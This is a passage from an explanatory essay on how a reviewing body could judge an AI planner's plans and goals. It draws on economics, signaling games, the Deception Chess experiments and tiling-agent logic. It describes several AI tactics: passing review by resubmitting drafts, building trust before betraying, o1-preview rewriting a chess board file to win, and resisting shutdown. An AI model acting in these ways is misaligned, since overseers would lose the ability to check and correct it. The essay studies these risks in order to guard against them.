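Planners that share the board's goals also choose among their drafts, but they gain little from choosing because most of their plans would have passed anyway. With three drafts, the board's confidence is already below 90%, even though its members read as carefully as before.

This calculation assumes that the review's mistakes are independent from one draft to the next. If a simulation rejects every draft that causes low pressure at the hospital, the planner can't get such a plan approved by writing more drafts. Writing more drafts is more likely to help where the board relies on judgment.

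A planner that can't predict the verdict can get the same advantage by resubmitting. Christiano's suggestion to send back work you can't check is sensible, but the board should keep track of how often it has done so, because a pass on the tenth attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, so a system that learns to earn high ratings will also learn to exploit those errors. He also argues that training an AI until a detector finds no bad intentions in its internal reasoning selects partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts the detector misses.

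#### The optimizer's curse

Picking the option that looks best can mislead people even when they all share the same goal. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if you choose the option with the highest estimated value, you should expect it to be worth less than its estimate. This is true even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is often one that came out too high.

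The entry *Optimizer's curse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces their illustration. Three options are each worth zero, and the estimate of each one's value has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so people who trust it will expect an average gain of 0.85 and get nothing. With 1,000 worthless options, the highest estimate would average about 3.2.

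The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, a result that Smith and Winkler (2007) reaffirmed in a correction to some of their figures. If one option is far better than the rest, it is usually chosen because it is better, not because an error inflated its estimated value.

You can partly correct for the optimizer's curse by moving each estimate toward the average, with less reliable estimates moved further. Smith and Winkler did this with a statistical method called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. So did a separate article published a year later, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by one of that article's coauthors.

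This correction works if you know roughly how large the errors are and nobody is choosing them. It isn't enough for a board whose planner has goals that conflict with the board's and knows where the members tend to go wrong. The members' average error on ordinary plans may be small, but the planner can submit a plan on which their error is large.

#### Recommending what will be approved

An adviser who mostly shares the reviewer's goals can still favor plans that look good. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who, like the decision-maker, wants the best project, but who gives no weight to the benefits of doing nothing. In the model, this adviser sometimes recommends a better-looking project even when another would be better for both of them.

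Che and colleagues illustrate this with two projects. The value of project 1 is equally likely to be anything from 1/3 to 4/3, and the value of project 2 anything from 0 to 1. If the adviser always recommends the better one, project 1 is worth 0.91 on average when recommended, and project 2 is worth 0.78.

If doing nothing is worth 0.8, the decision maker would reject an honest recommendation of project 2, so the adviser has a reason to name project 1 instead. The equations imply that the adviser recommends project 2 only when it is at least 20% better than project 1, and the decision maker then accepts it five times out of six. When project 2 is only 10% better, both sides end up with the worse project.

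The water board's planner might similarly recommend replacing old mains, which looks sensible and is easier for the board to understand, instead of a cheaper and better scheme that depends on strange valve settings.

### Bosses, subordinates and interested experts

Economists studied the problem of approving proposals from better-informed people before anyone had to approve an AI system's plans. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who always accepts a subordinate's proposals has formal authority but no real authority.

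In the model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The project that is best for the boss pays the boss B. The subordinate's favorite project pays the boss αB on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests match. At least one project would be so bad for the boss that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing.

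The boss learns what the projects pay with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks the best project. An uninformed boss accepts the subordinate's proposal if there is one. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the boss can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6, and the boss has a 30% chance of learning the payoffs while the subordinate has an 80% chance. On average, the boss gets 30 from the cases in which the boss is informed and 33.6 from those in which the boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, or 63.6 in total.

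The boss gains less from investigating as their interests come closer together. Becoming informed is worth 52 on average when α is 0.6, but only 24 when α is 0.95. In a version where investigating delays a product launch, the boss approves without checking if α is high enough, and checks less when time is short.

The water board's model gives a similar result. If the board starts out 99% confident in the planner's goals, it is still about 91% confident after a plan fails a review with a 95% catch rate. It would approve the plan whether it passed or failed, so reviewing it wastes time.

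But the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model has less to fear than the water board does. The subordinate's favorite project is never worse for the boss than doing nothing, so an uninformed boss can safely accept it. Aghion and Tirole also consider a subordinate who might propose a harmful project. If the subordinate has evidence the boss can verify, the boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves the proposal isn't harmful.

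The water board could likewise require proof that the hospital will keep its water supply, in a form the board can check. This protects only against harms the board knows to ask about.

The subordinate also decides how much to help the boss investigate. In the model, a subordinate whose interests are far enough from the boss's does better by withholding information that would make checking easier, because an informed boss is more likely to overrule the proposal. A planner with conflicting goals likewise has a reason to write a plan that is hard to read, so the planner's goals may affect the catch rate as well as the board's starting odds.

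#### What an interested expert can communicate

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, ask how much an expert can tell a decision maker when their preferences differ and the decision maker can't verify the expert's report. In their model, the expert can credibly report only a range containing the truth, and the ranges can be narrower when their preferences are closer.

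Suppose the right repair budget is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10 million, and only the planner knows the right amount. The board wants to spend exactly that amount, but the planner always wants to spend $1 million more than that. If the board believed any exact figure the planner reported, the planner would add $1 million to the right amount.

In the standard version of the model, the best the planner can do is say whether the right amount is below or above $3 million. The board then spends the middle of that range, $1.5 million or $6.5 million. If the right amount is exactly $3 million, the planner wants $4 million, which is equally far from both budgets. The planner prefers the smaller budget if the right amount is lower than $3 million and the larger one if it is higher, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

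If the planner wanted only $100,000 extra, it could credibly distinguish seven ranges. If it wanted more than $2.5 million extra, the board couldn't learn anything from its report.

The water board can check part of the plan, which is an advantage over the decision maker in this model, who can't check anything. But the board may have no idea how the planner's preferences differ from its own, while the decision maker knows exactly how the expert's differ.

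### When an enemy can act like a friend

The planner's past behavior is one source of evidence about its goals. Arbital suggests that if an agent's earlier actions had results that people can describe compactly, people might infer that these results were its goal and expect similar ones in future. For example, a system that has halved leakage in ten towns was probably trying to reduce leakage.

Yudkowsky objects that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behavior to deceive people, including about what it wants. Signaling games model when behavior reveals whether an agent is a friend or an enemy. In what Sobel calls a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so the observer can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, and the observer learns nothing. The board is in this position in the bottom row of the approval table,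 where good and bad plans pass equally often.

A signal can separate the types if it is harder for one of them to send than for the other. In the standard example, able workers get more education because they find it easier than less able workers do, so employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability even if the graduate learned nothing useful.

Miller and colleagues show how this applies to advice. A player may open two doors, one after the other, and keep whatever is behind them. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. Before each choice, an adviser who knows what is behind every door recommends one. The adviser may be a friend or an enemy.

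A friend recommends the great prize first. An enemy would never do this to win the player's trust, because the most it could take away afterward is the small prize. So if the player finds the great prize, they can trust the second recommendation.

The game could also include a trap that works only if the player opens it second, and that loses the player more than the great prize is worth. The enemy could then recommend the great prize first to earn the player's trust, and recommend the trap second. The first recommendation would be just as helpful as before, but it would no longer show that the adviser is a friend.

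By this reasoning, ten successful repair plans are good evidence of a planner's goals if a hostile planner would have had to give up more in those towns than it could gain later. If the eleventh plan gives the planner an opportunity that the first ten didn't, such as control of a whole region's water, the first ten are weaker evidence of its goals but still evidence of its skill.

Following an adviser who is probably an enemy can make sense. If a player may open only one of ten doors and knows nothing about them, they have a 10% chance of finding the prize by guessing, so they should follow an adviser who is more than 10% likely to be a friend. Similarly, a chess player who is about to lose may as well try a suspicious suggestion. The water board, however, needs 90% confidence because it can refuse the plan and keep what it has.

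#### The Deception Chess games

Miller and colleagues proposed training AI advisers of both types for chess. In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) reports a test with human advisers. Alex, a weak player rated very roughly 800–900, played a chess program that Zane rated at 1200–1300. Three players rated up to about 1600 discussed each move with him in an online chat. One of them, Zane, was trying to help Alex win, and the other two were secretly trying to make him lose. Alex knew that some of the advice was dishonest but not who was giving it.

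Alex won, but afterward he was 70% confident that Aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest adviser. He had focused on judging the moves, not on testing the advisers. He avoided risky positions and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. He found it much easier to compare the suggested moves than to think of a good one himself.

Distrust hurt the honest adviser, Zane, as well as the liars. Near the end, Zane suggested a sacrifice that would have led to a simple win, but the others were suspicious and Alex played something else. Earlier, Zane had recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer, one of the liars, thought it was the best move and tried to talk Alex out of it by making up a threat to trap the queen. A chess program later showed that the threat was real, so Aphyer's lie had kept Alex from a move that might have lost the game.

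In a second game, Max, who was new to chess, had one honest and two dishonest advisers, all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. At the decisive moment, one of the liars told him to capture a rook, and the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder. Max was running out of time and took the rook, which let his opponent capture his queen, and he lost the game. Afterward he said he was sure that this adviser was lying, though he hadn't realized there were two liars.

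Alex won by judging the moves, even though he misjudged his advisers. Max lost despite correctly suspecting a liar, perhaps because the gap in skill between him and his advisers was larger, and they could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him. But Max was also short of time and confused by chess notation, and Zane organized only these two games.

The first result is also weaker than it looks. Both liars began by giving good advice to earn trust. Aphyer planned to betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the game ended before he could do much damage. Nobody had Alex play the same program without advisers, so we can't tell how much the advisers helped.

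### Plans with nobody behind them

The argument for trust may seem to apply only when the planner is an agent with goals. Suppose the board's plan came from a simple search program that generates a million random valve schedules, simulates each one, and prints the one with the least leakage. The program has no desires, so it can't resent the board or wait for a chance to betray it.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, argued in 2023 that a plan can itself be dangerous. He imagined picking a random plan from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as running a detailed simulation of a human brain at high speed. Bensinger thinks carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

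His reason is that achieving something so difficult usually takes enough knowledge and power to do many other dangerous things. Instrumental convergence adds to the danger, since successful plans tend to involve gathering resources and removing anyone who might interfere. Yudkowsky's remark in *AGI Ruin* that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead" explains why a machine might resist being switched off.

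Nobody has measured what proportion of successful plans would be deadly, and real systems don't draw plans at random. Many systems learn from human writing, so their plans may be much more like human ones. Bensinger replies that a system capable of such difficult work might imitate people by a process very unlike human thought. That is possible, but the proportion of dangerous plans is still unknown. The argument is also much weaker for modest tasks, since a town can halve its leakage without gaining much power over anything.

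Still, Bensinger's example shows that the argument for trust doesn't need a planner with desires. Without such a planner, the "goal" is the criterion that the search used to choose the plan. The search selected the plan only for low leakage, so the board should worry about the hospital for the same reason as before.

A plan can meet the criterion in a way people didn't expect. In an experiment described in *Entries Tagged "chess"*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, researchers told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. When o1-preview, one of the models, was losing, it reasoned that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the file that recorded the positions of the pieces.

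If a search program has no agent behind it and scores schedules only by leakage, it has no tendency to favor schedules whose harms are hard to see. A review that catches 95% of ordinary bad plans might then catch about 95% of the program's bad plans too. But if someone adds the board's approval to the score, the program will keep whichever drafts pass, like the planner that wrote 45 drafts, and the catch rate could fall even if no one intends to deceive the board.

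The members can also read the program's scoring rule, but they usually can't do this with a system that learned to plan through training. Yudkowsky argues that training a system on a criterion doesn't ensure that the system adopts that criterion as its own goal. His example is that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. The water board could know exactly how the developers scored its planner during training and still be wrong about what goal the planner now pursues.

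## Approving an agent without knowing what it will do

Suppose the water board stops voting on plans and connects its system directly to the valves, so that the system can respond to leaks as they happen. The members no longer have a plan to read, so they have to decide whether to run the system at all. That means judging thousands of future choices without knowing what any of them will be.

IBM's programmers were in this position when they ran Deep Blue against Kasparov. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* points out that they knew how the program searched through possible continuations, which justified an abstract belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively. They knew more from the code about the program's aim than about its strength. They had understood an earlier version in the same way in 1996, and Kasparov beat it four points to two.

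*Vingean reflection* is reasoning about whether to build or run an agent whose exact future choices you can't know. The agent can be your own later self. A chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't yet know what the extra thoughts will be, but expects them to help because they will be aimed at winning.

Because of Vinge's principle, a reviewer can't work out what a smarter agent would do in every situation. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe checking intelligent programs as different in kind from checking simple ones. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general that runs a whole war would be a different problem, because a general has far more freedom to devise unexpected strategies.

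### Proving something about every action

Researchers use the name *tiling agents* for agents that build successors very similar to themselves, like identical tiles repeating across a floor. Their way of respecting Vinge's principle is a rule that a parent may mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every" and "there is". If S is the successor and G is the goal, the parent should try to prove

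∀b (S does b → b achieves G).

In words, for every action b, if the successor does b, then b achieves the goal. The parent must not rely on a statement such as "The successor will close valve 14", because that would mean predicting a particular choice.

People can already prove some statements of this form. Suppose the board's system simulates every valve schedule it considers and discards any that lets the hospital's pressure fall below a set limit. Someone who reads the code can prove that every schedule the system carries out has passed the simulation, without seeing any of them. In the same way, we know that a chess program will make only legal moves.

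Approving an agent without knowing what it will do is easy when a fixed test checks the actions its search proposes before it takes them. It gets much harder when a successor uses its own reasoning to decide which actions are good enough.

### The Löbian obstacle

The best-studied model of this harder case is an agent that acts only on mathematical proofs. MIRI's *New report*, which introduces a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares, explains why this model is used instead of the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. The standard theory usually assumes logical omniscience, and a logically omniscient parent could work out everything its successor would do, so the theory doesn't reflect Vinge's principle. MIRI thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but considered this the best formal model of abstract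 reasoning then available.

Let T be the agent's theory, meaning its axioms and rules of proof, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". The trouble arises as follows:

1. The parent acts only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. It considers building a successor, S, that uses the same theory and follows the same rule.
3. By reading S's code, the parent can prove that whenever S does b, T proves that b achieves the goal.
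4. But the parent needs to prove that whenever S does b, b really does achieve the goal.
5. To close the gap, it needs the premise that if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b does achieve it. This premise has the form □φ → φ.

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. The parent can therefore derive the premise in T only for statements that T already proves, even though anyone who uses a theory presumably believes what it proves.

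If T contained the premise for every statement, including "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1. T would then be inconsistent and prove everything, including that draining the reservoir would reduce leakage, so the parent would approve any successor. If T is consistent, the parent can have the premise only for actions that T already proves will work. It would have to check S's possible actions one by one, which is the work it wanted a smarter successor to do.

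The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement ψ that refers to itself. Let ψ be "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such statements in ordinary arithmetic.

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T can also prove that it proves ψ.
2. Putting these together, T proves φ.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if T proves ψ, then T proves φ.
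4. By assumption, T proves that if T proves φ, then φ.
5. Combining these results, T proves that if T proves ψ, then φ. But that is ψ.
6. So T really does prove ψ, and by the reasoning in the first two steps, it proves φ.

People can trust a machine despite Löb's theorem. Mathematicians accept proofs that Lean has checked, although nobody can use Lean's own logic to prove that this logic is consistent. The water board could likewise believe that T is reliable for reasons outside T. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the agent the board has approved must rely on T alone to justify building an equally capable successor.

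### Successors with weaker theories, and proofs that proofs will exist

One remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. If T₁ is a theory T₀ plus the premise that whatever T₀ proves is true, an agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, because Löb's theorem restricts only what a theory can prove about its own proofs. An agent that starts with T₅, built up the same way, can have five generations of descendants, but each generation can prove less than its parent, while an agent that wants to improve itself needs successors that can prove more.

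Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on tiling agents and looked for ways to keep the chain from running out. In a construction by Fallenstein called *parametric polymorphism*, the theory's level is a number that falls by one with each generation. Because the number is unspecified, parent and successor can use the same code. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein still described such results as partial solutions.

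*Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 post, presents a simpler remedy using a program that can accept or refuse a piece of chocolate and can accept or refuse another program as its successor. The designer wants every program in the resulting chain to accept the chocolate.

We call a program good if every chain of successors that starts with it accepts the chocolate. A program that accepts a successor only if T proves the successor is good will reject an exact copy of itself. To prove that the copy is good, T would have to prove that every program it proves good really is good, and Löb's theorem rules that out.

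The remedy is to redefine "good". A program is now good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves are good in this new sense. The designer built the copy to accept the chocolate and to accept only successors that come with such a proof. Proving in T that the copy is good therefore requires only the trivial premise that if there is a proof, there is a proof.

Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can conclude that the whole chain will accept the chocolate. The program can't reach this conclusion itself, and it still rejects some safe successors. For example, it rejects a program that looks for a proof that a proof exists, even though such a program meets the same standard indirectly. The post calls the remedy brittle and traces the idea to a comment from thirteen years earlier.

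The same idea may be useful to programmers. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each change a program makes to itself should carry a proof. This would make it possible to prove properties of systems that can rewrite their own code.

### Trusting an agent without a proof

A reader of the chocolate post asked whether a small chance of failure would be acceptable. If each new program has a 1% chance of refusing the chocolate, the chance that all 100 programs in a chain accept it is only about 37%. If the chance of refusal starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total risk stays below 2% however long the chain gets. A self-improving agent would therefore have to become more reliable at choosing successors with each generation.

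*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites an observation by Stuart Armstrong that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that many of the obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. Both can be right, because self-reference causes trouble for probabilities too. Consider the statement "the agent gives this statement a probability below one half". An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly can't give this statement a sensible one, because a probability below one half would make it true and any other would make it false. So avoiding Löb's theorem removes one proof that an agent can't trust its equals, but doesn't give the agent a reason to trust them.

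Demski and colleagues define trust this way: one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The definition covers an agent's attitude to its own later self. It also covers people's attitude to an AI system, where the question is whether people would have reason to wish the system were different. An AI system can also trust people in this sense, and one that does won't interfere when they come to change it or switch it off.

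An agent can distrust its later self even if its goals never change. In a standard puzzle, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45. Once the coin lands heads, paying loses $10. An agent that decides by what it knows at the time will refuse to pay, so before the flip it would like to modify its later self so that it pays. *Updateless decision theory*, which the researcher Wei Dai introduced, avoids this by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

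Demski and colleagues prove several results about updateless agents, beginning with an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. If its reward depends only on its outward behavior, this agent gains nothing by modifying itself. But it has nothing left to work out later, so the result doesn't address the problem that Vinge's principle poses.

Their main result is about an agent that makes each choice separately. It doesn't know what it will do in other situations, but it knows that it will do whatever it then expects to be best. Under a list of assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It trusts its later choices because it knows how it will make them, much as Deep Blue's programmers trusted the program's moves.

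Two of the assumptions are very strong. First, a modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and can't lead to further modifications, so the theorem doesn't cover a water system that could rewrite all its code. Second, the agent must expect its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best choice available. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that this assumption comes close to violating Vinge's principle.

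*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of working notes, tries to relax this last assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by a small amount ε, it expects to gain at most ε by modifying itself. The notes also argue that the shortfall can shrink to zero on average as the agent learns. But guaranteeing the best result requires the agent to explore, which is dangerous when it is trying out a successor that it can't switch off.

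#### Trusting what you will believe later

A learning agent also needs some reason to expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, provides one. A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements the way a betting market sets prices, adjusting them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

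A logical inductor can have Vingean uncertainty about its own thinking. A comment on *Working through a small tiling result* summarizes how it comes to trust its future self. Suppose it learns that its future self will give some statement a probability of p. As time goes on, its probability for the statement, given this information, approaches p. If it learns that its future self will be 90% sure that some huge number is prime, it should be about 90% sure today, even without knowing what calculation its future self will have done.

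The guarantee holds only in the limit. It allows a finite amount of bad behavior, according to the comment, and Demski and colleagues write that an inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything". A board that has to decide this month cannot tell whether the bad period is over. The guarantee also concerns one process at two times, so it gives people no reason to trust a separate AI system.

Demski is now working on the case with two processes. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other, according to *Abram Demski*, MATS's description of his research for people applying to work with him. He has put aside the puzzles about updateless agents for now to model something closer to what happens in AI companies.

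#### Agents that predict themselves

Standard theories of learning treat an agent's actions as separate from the world it predicts. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study idealized agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent's predictions converge to the truth if the possibilities it starts with include the true universe, with the agent in it.

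Such an agent can learn about others by observing itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. An agent playing against its exact copy can expect the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

This reasoning relies on similarity, so it is most useful for predicting equals. Knowing what you would do in a chess position doesn't tell you what a better player would do. The condition about the true universe is also hard to meet. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with reflective oracles, mathematical devices that no real computer can fully reproduce.

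### Trusting beliefs, competence and goals

"Trust" covers several attitudes that can come apart. Demski separates them with the idea of endorsement. Let P₁ be Alice's probabilities and P₂ be Bob's. Alice endorses Bob's belief about X if

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p.

In words, if Alice learned that Bob gives X a probability of p, she would give X that probability too. Suppose a coin has landed and only Bob has looked at it. Alice thinks heads and tails are equally likely, but if she learned that Bob was 99% sure of heads, she would be 99% sure as well. She doesn't have to think Bob is always right. The quotation marks show that Bob's opinion is a fact about the world, and Alice has to connect that fact with the coin before she can learn anything about the coin from it.

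Bob's opinions can be useful to Alice even if she doesn't endorse them. If only 70% of the mains he is 90% sure will burst actually do, she should treat his 90% as 70%.

Choices need a separate definition. If Bob is choosing among three doors and his average answer is 2, he may be sure of door 2, or he may have no idea which door is best. Demski therefore writes C₁ and C₂ for the methods by which Alice and Bob choose from a set of options A. If U is some goal, Alice endorses Bob's choice as a way of pursuing U when

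C₁(A | "C₂(A) = a") = a,

where both of them choose with U in mind. In words, if Alice wanted U and learned that Bob had picked a, she would pick a too. If U is Bob's goal, the formula describes trust in his competence. If Alice would copy his choice in pursuit of her own goal, she trusts him in a stronger sense, which requires his goals to be close enough to hers.

| What the water board trusts | The test | How the system could fail it |
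|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs | The board would adopt its probability that a main will burst | It is overconfident |
| Its competence | If the board had the system's goal, it would copy the system's choice | A local engineer can see a better way to reach that goal |
| Its choices on the board's behalf | With its own goal, the board would copy the system's choice | It chooses whatever creates the most digging |

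Suppose the construction company's system estimates that one schedule has a 70% chance of halving the leakage and another has a 60% chance. It chooses the first, which requires twice as much digging. The board could accept both estimates and still choose the second schedule because it is cheaper. In the Deception Chess games, the dishonest advisers were much stronger players than the people they advised. Someone who shared their aim of losing would have done well to follow their advice.

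This separation is harder to use than it looks, because Demski's formula is about what Bob believes, not what he reports. Reporting a probability is an action, so Bob may choose what to report to serve his goals. A system that wants more digging could believe the cheaper schedule has a 60% chance but report 30%. To adopt a planner's forecasts while rejecting its decisions, the board needs some way to discover what the planner believes, such as checking earlier forecasts against what happened. Even a perfect record wouldn't rule out a later false report if lying then served the planner's goals.

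#### Why advisers can't always be ranked

Demski also used endorsement to compare advisers. If Alice would follow Carol even after learning Bob's choice, but wouldn't follow Bob after learning Carol's, then she trusts Carol more. He expected this ranking to be transitive, so that anyone who trusted Z more than Y and Y more than X would also trust Z more than X, but a reader found a counterexample.

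A fair coin lies hidden, and Alice wins if she names the side facing up. Y peeks and names the correct side three times out of four. Z also peeks and is right 99 times out of 100. X doesn't tell Alice anything about the coin, but raises a flag whenever Z is wrong.

If Alice hears from X and Y, she follows Y, because the flag gives her no information about the coin or Y. If she hears from Y and Z, she follows Z, who is right about 97% of the time when they disagree. But if she hears from X and Z, she goes against Z whenever the flag is up. So she trusts Y more than X and Z more than Y, but she can't just follow Z and ignore X.

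An adviser who knows nothing about a problem can therefore still correct the best expert on it. For example, a pressure reading at the hospital can show that the planner's map of the pipes is wrong, even though the gauge can't be used to plan repairs. The board should keep listening to its local engineers even though the system plans better than they do.

#### When matching the expert is too strict

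The philosophers Kevin Dorst, Benjamin Levinstein and colleagues argued in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that Alice shouldn't always adopt an expert's exact probability. Suppose an expert gives rain a 60% chance but isn't sure that 60% is her probability, because she isn't sure how her own evidence adds up. If Alice learns the figure, she knows something the expert doesn't. The expert might change her mind if she learned it too, and Alice should take that into account.

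They propose a weaker condition called *total trust*. Let E₁(V) be Alice's estimate of some quantity V, and E₂(V) the expert's. Alice totally trusts the expert if, for every quantity V and every number t,

E₁(V | E₂(V) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If Alice learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, her own estimate will be at least t. This provably holds exactly when, in any decision, Alice would rather take the option the expert's beliefs recommend than any option she could choose in advance.

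Under the theorem, trust in the expert's beliefs justifies trust in her decisions only if she chooses by Alice's values. If she chooses by her own, Alice can totally trust her beliefs and still have good reason to make the decision herself. The theorem therefore doesn't help us judge the goals of a planner, even one as well informed as the water board's.

### When nobody can read the design

Most of these results assume that the reviewer knows how the agent makes its choices. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search, the parent in the tiling model reads its successor's code, and the updateless agent in *Understanding Trust* is certain of its own decision rule. Endorsement requires less, because Alice could trust Bob from his record alone, but then her trust is only as reliable as that record. KataGo's excellent record didn't reveal a blind spot that someone later found by looking for it.

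Engineers can read every number in a trained neural network and every line of the program that runs it. But training sets those numbers, and no line of the program specifies what the network will pursue. Researchers can identify some of the concepts a network uses and can sometimes change its behavior by altering them, but this is far from proving that every action a large network takes will serve a goal such as keeping the hospital supplied.

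People can still prove things about ordinary code placed around a network, such as a separate program that blocks any valve command that fails the hospital simulation. This is useful whatever the network is trying to do, but an engineer would have to make sure the network couldn't rewrite the program.

Self-improving systems have moved away from proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites its own code only after it finds a proof that justifies the change. Recent coding agents also edit their own code, but their developers typically keep the versions that score well on programming tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's score doesn't match its potential for further improvement. An agent's current performance is therefore an unreliable guide to its descendants'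 skill, even though skill is much easier to test than goals.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that a revised system may adopt different preferences or relax its standards for accepting the next revision. Any guarantee about the old version then needs checking again, and nobody yet knows how well such guarantees hold over long sequences of updates to systems built on language models. If the water board's system could replace the part of itself that chooses its updates, approving today's version wouldn't settle whether next year's should stay connected to the valves.
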